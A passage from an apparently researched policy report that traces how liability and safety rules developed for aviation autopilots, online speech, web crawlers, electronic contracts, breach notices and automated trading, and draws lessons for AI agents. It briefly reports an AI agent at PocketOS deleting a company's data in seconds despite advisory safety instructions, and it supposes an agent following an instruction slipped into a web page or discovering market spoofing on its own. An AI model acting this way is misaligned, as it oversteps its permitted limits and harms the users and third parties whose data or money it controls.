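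In two cases, from 1975 and 1981, courts blamed pilots for not using the autopilot. In a 1962 case, the maker of an unguarded switch escaped liability because its manual warned that a pilot might move the switch by accident. When an autopilot malfunction injured a passenger on an American Airlines flight, a California appeals court required the airline to prove that nobody could have prevented it. Manufacturers sometimes lost. A jury held the aircraft maker Piper liable after hearing enough evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned, but a crash usually destroys such evidence.

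One federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Another requires that the pilot be able to switch off or overpower the autopilot. If the autopilot malfunctions in cruise, the plane must remain safe even if the pilot takes three seconds to act after noticing. On approach, the allowance is one second. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies behind these figures.

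Keeping responsibility on people meant that courts did not need a new theory of machine fault and passengers could sue an airline that could afford to pay, but it was less fair to pilots. Their attention drifts when automation does most of the flying, yet the rules expect them to take over suddenly in an emergency. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, news reports stressed the pilots' errors and mentioned only later that ice had blocked the speed sensors, a known problem that the airline had not yet fixed. Elish and Hwang call such an operator a "liability sponge" because one person absorbs the blame for failures across the whole system.

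Elish and Hwang draw on selected cases and the views of two aviation lawyers, so their evidence can't show how often courts blamed pilots unfairly. Airlines usually shared legal liability with their pilots, so unfair blame probably harmed pilots' reputations and careers more than their finances. Blaming pilots also gave designers less reason to fix confusing controls. Elish and Hwang want responsibility to extend to the engineers who design the software and its interface.

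A similar rule for AI agents would treat the user as the pilot in command. In aviation, that rule depends on a trained person who is watching and can take over. PocketOS's agent deleted the data in nine seconds, and the company's founder had no equivalent of a cockpit warning. *Development of Automation in Aviation and Public Perception*, by the law firm BLG, raises a similar concern about aircraft. Pilots could always shut down the older systems by hand, but newer AI systems may eventually fly without pilot input.

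### Why safety rules came sooner than for cars

Aviation's safety rules came quickly once Congress was ready. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes several earlier bills that failed because the industry was divided, the public distrusted aircraft makers and some politicians wanted to leave regulation to the states. In September 1925 General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect after a navy airship crashed. President Coolidge, who feared that Congress would create an expensive new department, appointed a board led by the banker Dwight Morrow. It heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926, less than eight months after the board first met.

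A 1925 act let the Post Office pay private companies to carry mail. This drew large investors into aviation, which Downs thinks made federal regulation inevitable. TIME's *Aeronautics* (1930) reported that no passenger line could expect to make money without a mail contract. The government therefore had unusual power over the industry, which it did not always use well. In 1934 it cancelled every airmail contract after a Senate investigation into favouritism. Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI agents, but the leading AI companies have many private customers and depend far less on any single buyer.

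Aviation leaders asked for regulation because they thought the public would not trust flying without it. State rules also conflicted. West Virginia set a minimum height of 2,500 feet over towns, while the federal minimum was 1,000. An industry's request is not enough by itself to bring regulation. Car makers had lobbied for a federal law by 1907 and did not get national licensing. Such requests also do not always serve the public. Airlines sought the economic regulation that Congress passed in 1938, which let officials control fares and routes. Huebert argues that this enriched a few companies at passengers' expense until Congress ended most of it in 1978. Some AI companies have also asked for shared limits, but mainly on future models, and they would have reason to prefer limits that smaller rivals could not meet.

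Regulators also had few companies to watch. Four airlines dominated domestic travel by the mid-1930s, according to *A Historical Perspective*, a history of the Federal Aviation Administration. Similarly, a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so rules for developers could spread as aviation rules did. Rules for users may spread more like driver's licences, because almost any business can run an AI agent.

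Disasters mattered more to later reforms than to the 1926 act. Crashes killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and a US senator in 1935. Congress then held an inquiry, and in 1938 it created a separate board to investigate accidents because critics thought the existing bureau was too close to the airlines. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and the Federal Aviation Act followed two years later. The 65 mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 to 1955 had brought no comparable response, so the shock of one event seems to have mattered more than the total number of collisions. Most road deaths came a few at a time, and failures by AI agents are often even less visible. The public learned of the PocketOS deletion because its founder chose to write about it, but other companies that lose data may say nothing.

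International borders explain European aviation rules better than American ones. Before the First World War, the French lawyer Paul Fauchille argued that the air should be open to all nations, like the high seas. Wartime bombing made governments insist on controlling their own airspace, and the Paris Convention recognized their right to do so in 1919. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and did not adopt national rules until 1926. AI agents cross borders more often than planes, which gives governments a reason to agree on rules. But a government can refuse a plane permission to land, while it may not know that an agent on a foreign server has entered a company's systems.

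## The internet: early statutes, shifting case law and informal conventions

The United States adopted a national rule on liability for online speech in 1996, five years after the World Wide Web opened to the public. National safety rules took 23 years for flying and 71 for new cars. Politicians still argue about the speech rule 30 years later. In contrast, a few programmers agreed by email in 1994 on a convention for web robots, and it worked for decades without a statute.

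| Rule | First | Years after 1991 | Median state | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 1986 | 5 years before | national from the start | national from the start |
| Section 230, on liability for users' posts | 1996 | 5 | national from the start | national from the start |
| Uniform act on electronic contracts | 1999 | 8 | 2001, 2 years after the first | Illinois, 2021, 22 years after the first (New York wrote its own law) |
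| Notice of data breaches | 2002 | 11 | 2006, 4 years after the first | Alabama, 2018, 16 years after the first |

The lags in the table are counted from 1991. Counting from 1979, when home users could first dial in to commercial services such as CompuServe, would add 12 years to each one.

### Who answers for what users post

Under defamation law, a newspaper is liable for the letters it prints, but a bookshop is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what was in it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated the online service CompuServe like the bookshop because it had no chance to read the newsletter at issue before carrying it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user had accused a brokerage firm of fraud on a message board run by Prodigy, a rival service. A New York state judge treated Prodigy like the newspaper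 because it had content guidelines and software that screened posts for offensive words.

Courts could decide both cases under general law, as Dickinson would expect, but the Prodigy ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. A higher court might have corrected it, but the parties settled. The ruling came in May 1995, the House of Representatives voted 420 to 4 for a remedy in August, and President Clinton signed it the following February as Section 230 of the Communications Act. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of something another person wrote, and the service can remove posts it considers objectionable without losing that protection.

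*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) tested how far the protection went. A hoaxer had posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, along with the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. At the peak, Zeran received an angry call about every two minutes. He complained, America Online removed the post, and more appeared. Zeran argued that America Online, like a bookshop, had to act once it knew about a problem. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a service that faced liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed the ruling. The author of a post could still be liable, but nobody identified the hoaxer.

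By 1997, Section 230 had therefore given a clear answer to who pays, but the dispute over whether it is the right answer has since grown. In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies were good for the country, according to *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The parties then came to want opposite changes. Democrats mostly want companies to lose protection for matters such as harassment and civil rights violations, which would push them to remove more content. Many Republicans think companies remove too much. Republican Representative Hageman proposes letting companies remove only unlawful material, instead of anything "otherwise objectionable", according to her office's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act*. Congress has made one major cut to the protection,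 a 2018 exception for sex trafficking.

Some members of Congress now hope a deadline will force a compromise. Ten senators from both parties introduced U.S. Congress' *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the section. According to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025), the repeal would take effect two years after enactment and push technology companies to negotiate. Hageman's bill, U.S. Congress' *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), set the end date at December 31, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) reported a March Senate hearing on possible changes, and a resolution before the California Assembly (2026) urged Congress to adopt a two-year sunset.

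Websites have relied on Section 230's protection for thirty years, which makes it hard to remove, much as Collingridge observed of the car. Lake County News' *Law that built the internet turns 30* (2026) predicts that repeal would expose platforms to more lawsuits and that compliance costs could keep new companies out. *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* (2026), by the digital-rights group EFF, accepts that people have legitimate complaints about the largest companies but argues that Section 230 is the wrong target. The time to settle is six years if consistent court rulings are enough, and at least 35 if serious dispute must also end.

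Section 230 protects a company from liability for what somebody else wrote, but it probably protects the company much less when its own AI agent writes the message.

### A text file that asks robots to keep out

Early web crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, could overload a small site. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a remedy, and members of a mailing list for crawler developers and operators agreed on it within months. A site owner puts a plain text file called robots.txt at a fixed address, with entries listing the parts of the site that a particular crawler, or all crawlers, should not visit. A crawler that follows the convention reads the file before anything else, but the file cannot block one that ignores it.

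The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's main technical standards, adopted robots.txt as a formal standard only in September 2022, 28 years after the convention began. The standard includes a warning that the file does not control access. By then most large search engines had followed the convention for decades. They needed pages to index, and site owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent, so both sides had a reason to follow it.

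AI assistants weaken that exchange, because a user who reads the assistant's answer may never visit the site. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) covers measurements for the first half of 2026 by TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses content. The measurements concern page fetchers, which load a page when someone asks an assistant a question. About 15% of the fetchers TollBit identified reached pages that European sites had marked as off limits. Three of them, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, did so on nearly half of the sites that named them.

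TollBit sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in finding violations, and it counts every request to a forbidden page even if the operator never promised to obey robots.txt, as many have not. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow the file, and its documentation now says the rules may not apply because a person asked for the page. Perplexity and Google take the same position on similar fetchers, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file. A bot's count can also be low because few sites have written a rule for it. Only 9% of European sites name Anthropic's fetcher, compared with 26% in North America.

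The companies therefore disagree about what the norm covers. In 1994 a robot was a program that roamed the web on its own schedule, and a browser was a program a person used. An AI agent that opens a page because its user asked a question has features of both. Site owners mostly care whether a person sees the page and its advertisements, while the companies emphasize that a person made the request.

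Some site owners no longer rely on voluntary compliance. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for more than 20% of web domains, can refuse a request before it reaches the site. In July 2026 it announced that from September 15, domains new to its service would by default block AI agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements. Like Railway's delay on deletions, this rule comes from a single company. Site owners can change the setting, but a blocked agent cannot ignore it as it could ignore robots.txt.

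### Bots in court

Companies that wanted a court order against bots first turned to *trespass to chattels*, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a federal judge in Ohio ordered a bulk emailer to stop sending advertisements to CompuServe's subscribers, because the messages took up capacity on CompuServe's equipment and drove customers away.

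Judges then disagreed about how much harm a claim required. Bidder's Edge ran a site that let shoppers compare listings from many auction sites. Its crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered the company to stop, partly because other companies would do the same if the court allowed it, and their combined traffic could slow the site.

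California's highest court took a narrower view of trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The court ruled 4–3 that this was not trespass, because the emails neither damaged nor slowed Intel's computers. The time staff spent reading and discussing them did not count as harm to the computers.

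This history partly supports Dickinson's view. Judges adapted an old tort to email and crawlers without help from a legislature. But it took six years and three cases to establish how much harm was enough, and the last ruling bound only courts applying California law. The *Hamidi* rule also fits AI agents badly. If a million people each send an agent to the same small shop's website, no single agent slows the server, but together they may shut it down. The judge in the eBay case, by contrast, considered what would happen if everyone did the same.

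### A hacking law meets the office computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offered companies a claim that did not depend on the old tort. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with what a House report called "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files". It punished people who used certain computers, mainly the government's, without authorization or beyond the authorization they had. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which in practice means any machine connected to the internet. Victims could also sue. Dickinson compares the result to a federal law of trespass for computers, and uses the act as a case study in what goes wrong when legislators respond to a new technology.

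Employers commonly limited what staff could do on office computers, so an employee who broke the rules, even by checking personal email, might have exceeded authorized access. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this for years. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the act for the first time, 35 years after Congress passed it. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, which his department's policy forbade. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database. Under this reading, an employee violates the act by opening a payroll folder that is closed to her, but not by misusing a sales folder she is allowed to open.

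Justice Thomas, dissenting, objected that the majority had judged a 1980s law by how people use computers now. Dickinson concludes more generally that a law aimed at a narrow problem can come to govern far more conduct as habits change. But the act's main fault was a loose phrase, and Dickinson elsewhere prefers loose duties that judges can develop. Judges took 35 years to narrow this phrase, which is also evidence that courts are slow. Dickinson's argument is stronger on the danger of vague crimes, because they let prosecutors choose whom to threaten with prison. That is a more serious risk than the money someone may lose under a vague duty of care.

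The act also shaped the main dispute over *scraping*, the automated copying of web pages. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2017 LinkedIn demanded that it stop, and hiQ sued. A federal appeals court sided with hiQ in 2019, finding that copying pages anyone can see without a password was probably not access "without authorization". The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and it reached the same conclusion in April 2022. But that November a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December hiQ, which had nearly shut down by then, accepted a judgment of $500,000.

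After five years of litigation, hiQ had probably not committed a computer crime but owed half a million dollars for breach of contract. The rulings did not settle how the law treats access to password-protected pages. An AI agent might sign in with its user's password even though the site forbids agents, which is the dispute in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent.

### Contracts that nobody read

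Lawyers wrote rules for contracts made by machines well before capable AI agents existed. In the 1990s, companies' computers were ordering supplies from one another, and those deals might not have been enforceable under old rules that required writing and signatures. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for states to adopt, defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means "used independently" to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, such agents can form a contract with each other even if nobody knew what they had done.

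Under section 14, the bakery cannot escape its flour order just because no human read it. In their comments, the drafters treat the program as its user's tool, but they also say that AI might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They expect courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The act covers mistakes in much less detail. A person who mistypes an order on a website can sometimes cancel it if the site gave no chance to correct the error. That rule protects individuals dealing with someone else's machine. The bakery is a business, and its own agent chose the wrong flour, so a judge would have to apply the ordinary law of mistake.

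The act spread quickly at first. California was the first state to adopt it, in September 1999, according to the law firm Thelen Reid's memo *California Is First State In Nation To Adopt Electronic Contracting Law*. Gabriel (2000), who took part in the drafting, counted 23 states by December 2000. A table kept by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, shows that the median state followed in 2001. The pace then fell, with Georgia adopting the act in 2009, Washington in 2020 and Illinois in 2021. DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) notes that New York kept its own statute and that California's version has many more exemptions than the uniform text.

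The late adoptions probably made little difference, because a federal act already covered the gap. Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in June 2000, and it took effect on October 1 (*E-Sign Versus State Electronic Signature Laws*). The act borrowed the uniform act's definition of an electronic agent almost word for word (Whitaker, 2001, *ESIGN & the UETA*). Under E-SIGN, courts may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. That condition could be hard to apply to an AI agent if the user never set a spending limit, or if a stranger slipped an instruction into a web page.

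It was easier to legislate quickly here than for cars because almost nobody lost anything. Buyers and sellers both wanted their contracts to hold, and the acts did not require anyone to change how they worked. The acts also did not address the harder question of who pays when software fails. CSIS reports that most such disputes are settled privately or decided by licence terms, which the seller usually writes. It quotes two legal scholars who had found no court that treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence.

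### How breach notices spread

In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had obtained their personal data, and it took effect in 2003. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint sent notices to Californians after criminals obtained records from it, and people elsewhere learned that their own states did not require such notices. Arkansas passed a similar law in March, and many more states followed that year.

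The median US state passed its data breach notification law in 2006, four years after California, according to the table in Hamilton's *Red, Blue & Purple Data Breach Laws* (2025). The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in 2018, 16 years after California, on March 21 and March 28 respectively (McDonald Hopkins, *50 out of 50*, 2018). The table lists Florida under 2014, the year of a replacement law. Florida's original law took effect in July 2005, according to PropertyCasualty360's *The Status of Data Breach Notification Laws in the United States* (2014), but correcting the entry does not change the median.

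Driver's licences took 28 years to reach the median state, seven times as long as breach laws. Breach laws had the advantage of costing the state very little, since companies send the notices, whereas licences need offices and examiners. Companies with customers in several states also had less reason to fight each new breach law, because they had to comply with the strictest ones anyway. Party politics mattered little, as half of the states acted while the two parties shared power.

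Congress never passed a general breach notification law. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, considers the state laws in effect a nationwide rule, but Hamilton stresses the burden that 50 versions place on small businesses, and 35 states have since changed the content of theirs. States that acted later tended to start with stricter laws. For each year a state waited, its first law had about 23% more of three demanding features: coverage of biometric data, coverage of medical data and a fixed deadline. This suggests that some late states learned from early ones, though the evidence is limited because only ten states had any of the three features in their first law.

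The effect of breach-notification laws on harm is harder to establish. Hamilton cites research indicating that they can reduce identity theft, but identity fraud still cost American adults $43 billion in 2023. People receive a notice only after a breach, so it mainly helps them limit the damage and gives companies a reason to prevent breaches they would be embarrassed to disclose.

These laws could apply to an AI agent that emailed customer records to a stranger, because the duty depends on what happened to the data, not on who or what sent it. They usually apply only if someone obtained the data without permission, so they probably would not have covered the deletion at PocketOS.

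## Finance: rules for automated trading

Automated trading resembles AI agents more closely than cars, aircraft or websites do. A trading program buys and sells without a person approving each order, reacts to other programs within thousandths of a second, and can lose large sums in minutes. Finance also got binding rules unusually soon after a disaster. Share prices collapsed on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, and five weeks later US regulators approved automatic halts in the trading of single stocks. But a record of every order, which they proposed in the month of the crash, took 14 years.

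### How an order reaches the market

When a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares, its program usually sends a "parent" order to a broker, a firm with the right to trade on the exchanges. The broker's software checks the order, and a router splits it into many small "child" orders and sends them to exchanges that have sellers. Each exchange matches buyers with sellers and keeps an *order book*, a list of unmatched offers. Many of those offers come from market makers, who offer to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices. By 2010 many market makers were *high-frequency traders*, whose programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds.

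The fund, the broker and the exchange can each stop a mistaken order. Some brokers used to let customers skip the broker's check and send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, a practice traders called "naked access".

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Two agencies investigated the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and other derivatives. The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large companies and trades on a single exchange in Chicago.

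Worry about Greek government debt had pushed prices down all day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the agencies' joint report that September, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 40,000, it would aim to sell 3,600.

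Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the order book held offers to buy about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and the price then recovered.

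By then the panic had spread to shares. Many firms cut back or stopped trading because prices were moving too fast, and they told investigators they couldn't be sure the prices were real. Procter & Gamble fell 36%. Some shares sold for a penny because the only offers to buy were placeholders that nobody had meant to honour. The plunge wiped out $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010). Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together they left the market without buyers. Kolt fears the same kind of collective harm from AI agents.

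That afternoon the exchanges decided who would bear the losses by cancelling trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the last price before 2:40. According to SEC testimony that month, 286 securities were affected. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not. Nobody could have known the cut-off while trading, and in September the SEC (2010) approved clearer rules for cancelling trades.

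### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function in its router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares already traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

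In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made the problem worse.

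Knight had some safeguards, but none could stop the router. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block orders, so the limit was only advisory, like the safety instructions given to PocketOS's agent. Employees had to notice the problem on a screen that didn't show the limits.

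The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above set limits, and it had applied to Knight for more than a year by the time of the loss. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost. Because trading firms bear the losses from such errors, they have a strong reason to prevent them even without a regulator. Companies that run AI agents may have less reason, because the data an agent deletes often belongs to someone else.

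### The responses and their dates

| Measure | Approved | Time since the flash crash | In force | Time since the flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts in single stocks | June 10, 2010 | 5 weeks | June 2010 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Market access rule | November 3, 2010 | 6 months | July 14, 2011 (in part) | 1 year 2 months |
| Price bands | May 31, 2012 | 2 years 1 month | due February 4, 2013 | 2 years 9 months |
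| Systems-integrity rule for exchanges | November 19, 2014 | 4 years 6 months | November 2015 | 5 years 6 months |
| Ban on spoofing in futures markets | July 21, 2010 | 11 weeks | first criminal conviction November 3, 2015 | 5 years 6 months |
| European rules on algorithmic trading | May 2014 | 4 years | January 3, 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
| Audit trail of all orders | July 18, 2012 | 2 years 2 months | July 15, 2024 | 14 years 2 months |

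Work on some of these rules began before the crash. The SEC had proposed the market access rule in January 2010, according to Cadwalader's *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*. The spoofing ban was part of a statute Congress wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. The lags in the table therefore make regulators look somewhat faster than they were.

Regulation looks even slower when measured from the arrival of the technology, as it was for cars and aircraft. The New York Stock Exchange began accepting orders by computer in 1976. In October 1987, programs that sold futures automatically as prices fell contributed to a crash, and a year later regulators approved halts for the whole stock market. By that count, the time to first rule was 12 years. The halts had been triggered only once, in 1997, by the time Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit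 breakers to control market volatility* (2012) described plans to revise them. No halt occurred during the flash crash, partly because the rules did not require one for a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m.

Other countries took years to adopt rules like the American ones. Germany passed its own law on high-frequency trading in 2013. The European Union's rules took effect about six and a half years after US brokers had to comply with the market access rule. The EU rules require firms to test their algorithms, to be able to cancel all their orders at once, and to identify the algorithm that produced each order.

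### Spoofing and the question of intent

*Spoofing* means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used a program that placed a small order to sell and then large orders to buy. Other programs responded to the large orders by raising their bids. Once the small order had sold at the better price, Coscia's program cancelled the large ones, all within a fraction of a second. It then did the reverse to buy the contracts back at a lower price. Coscia made about $1.4 million in some ten weeks. In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted him in the first criminal trial under the ban on spoofing, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

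The ban on spoofing applies only if the trader intended to cancel the orders. Prosecutors proved this partly through Coscia's programmer, who testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. If an AI agent told only to make money discovered spoofing on its own, prosecutors would have no such request to show a jury.

In another spoofing case, US prosecutors in April 2015 charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the flash crash. The joint report of 2010 had not mentioned him. His software had kept large orders to sell E-minis just far enough from the market price that they were unlikely to trade. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. Prosecutors also charged a programmer who had built software for Sarao, but dropped the case after the jury deadlocked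 in 2019. Spoofing law has therefore been effective against traders who intended their programs to spoof, but harder to apply to the people who write the programs.

### Why the halts took five weeks

The SEC (2010) approved the halts as a six-month trial. If the price of a stock in the S&P 500 moved by 10% or more within five minutes, every exchange would pause trading in it for five minutes. Several conditions made this possible so quickly:

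- The SEC already supervised the exchanges and could approve their rules, so nobody needed a new statute.
- Few organisations had to agree. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, met the exchanges' leaders, who then proposed the rules themselves.
- Each exchange controlled the trades on its own system, so it could halt a stock for every trader at once. Traders did not have to install anything.
- Everyone could agree on a simple sign of trouble, a large price change in a short time.
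- Records of the trading existed, and investigators could use them to work out what had happened.
- The halts were cheap and easy to reverse. The exchanges could adjust them during the trial, as Collingridge would have advised.

Records mattered less for the first rule than they did later. Berman explains that the CFTC assembled its data on the E-mini within weeks because the contract traded on one market. Each stock exchange had its own formats, so the SEC needed a dedicated team for three months to combine their data. The combined data were ready in mid-August, two months after the halts began. Regulators could stop a fall in prices before they understood its cause, much as Railway could delay deletions without knowing why an agent had requested them.

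The crash was also seen by millions of people and hurt the exchanges' reputations, so the exchanges had their own reasons to act.

After the stock market crash of October 1929, almost none of these conditions held. No federal agency supervised the exchanges, private associations that made their own rules. Kansas had passed a law on the sale of securities in 1911, and nearly every state followed, but sellers could avoid state laws by selling across state lines. Congress passed the Securities Act, which requires companies to disclose information when they sell shares to the public, in May 1933, three years and seven months after the crash. The Securities Exchange Act, which created the SEC, followed in June 1934, four years and seven months after the crash.

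Politics caused much of the delay. President Hoover preferred to let the exchanges reform themselves, and Senate hearings on Wall Street began only in 1932. After Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, Congress passed the first act within 12 weeks. Regulators were able to respond in five weeks in 2010 because Congress had already created the SEC in 1934.

### The rules that took longest

Rules took longer when they required many firms to change their own systems. Davis Polk's *SEC Adopts Regulation SCI to Strengthen Securities Market Infrastructure* explains that the SEC's policy on exchanges' technology was voluntary until the systems-integrity rule of 2014. The CFTC proposed rules for automated futures traders in 2015, including agency access to their source code. The industry objected, and in 2020, more than ten years after the flash crash began in the futures market, the agency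 replaced the proposal with general principles for exchanges.

The audit trail took the longest. It was meant to let regulators follow every order on every stock and options exchange, from placement to execution or cancellation. Berman said in October 2010 that with such a system he could have explained the crash months earlier. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) gives the main dates. The SEC proposed the system in May 2010 and ordered it in July 2012, but left the exchanges to design it jointly. They submitted a plan in 2014, replaced it in 2015 and won approval in November 2016. They chose a company to build the system in 2017 and replaced that company in 2019.

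The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the exchanges declared the audit trail complete in July 2024. It was planned for about 14.6 trillion records a year but received 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After objections about privacy, the exchanges stopped collecting names, addresses and other personal details.

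In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from 29 exchanges and associations and fund it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, expects the change to take until late 2027. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC not to dismantle the system any further. Rules for automated trading are therefore still unsettled 50 years after 1976 and 16 years after the flash crash.

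### Whether the rules worked

The halts on single stocks worked well enough at first for regulators to extend them. Berman called the trial a success after halts in about a dozen stocks, but wanted something that would let prices recover without a halt where possible, which price bands do. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, exchanges reject trades below $95 or above $105. They halt trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

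The bands faced a much harder test on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy sent prices down sharply at the opening. They set off 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a single one. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this reliably when only one of the two was halted, so many withdrew. Some large funds fell by more than a third within minutes, while the shares they held fell far less. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt.

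The rule suited single stocks but disrupted the links between them, although nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. The revised market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, during the first weeks of the pandemic. Trading resumed each time, but prices often kept falling, so the halts gave people time to think without necessarily calming them.

Sudden price swings also occurred in markets the stock rules did not cover. In October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and fell back within minutes, which an article on the LSE blog site compares with the flash crash.

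Controls inside firms have had mixed results since Knight. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems prevented most of the damage by automatically blocking $255 billion of the order. They passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion across Europe before the trader cancelled. The warnings that relied on the trader's attention failed. British regulators found that the trader had been able to dismiss them without reading them all, and fined the bank about £62 million.

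### Which conditions AI agents meet

AI agents that trade shares already fall under these rules. Most agents do other work, however, and the conditions for a quick response are only partly in place for them. No US agency supervises agents in general the way the SEC supervises exchanges. The leaders of the main AI companies could meet as quickly as the exchanges' leaders did, but their decisions would not bind people who run models with downloadable weights.

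An AI agent's actions do not all pass through one place. An AI company can cut off access to its own model, Cloudflare can block agents from the sites it protects, and Railway can delay deletions on its own servers, but each sees only part of what an agent does. Records are also scattered. AI companies, hosting services and users each keep some of them, as the stock exchanges did in 2010, with no common format. Combining such records can be slow and expensive even when a regulator orders it, as happened with the audit trail.

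For AI agents, the hardest condition to meet may be having a simple sign of trouble. A 10% price drop in five minutes is unusual whatever the reason, but an agent that deletes 48,000 files may be doing what its user asked. Most agent failures are also less public than a market crash.

Payments come closest to meeting all the conditions. Banks already have regulators, a few large networks process many of the payments, and a bank can measure how fast money is leaving one account or the whole bank. Regulators and banks could therefore adapt trading halts to stop a bank run caused by agents much sooner than they could adapt them to stop agents from deleting data or emailing customer records to strangers.

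## How quickly courts, legislatures and agencies change the law

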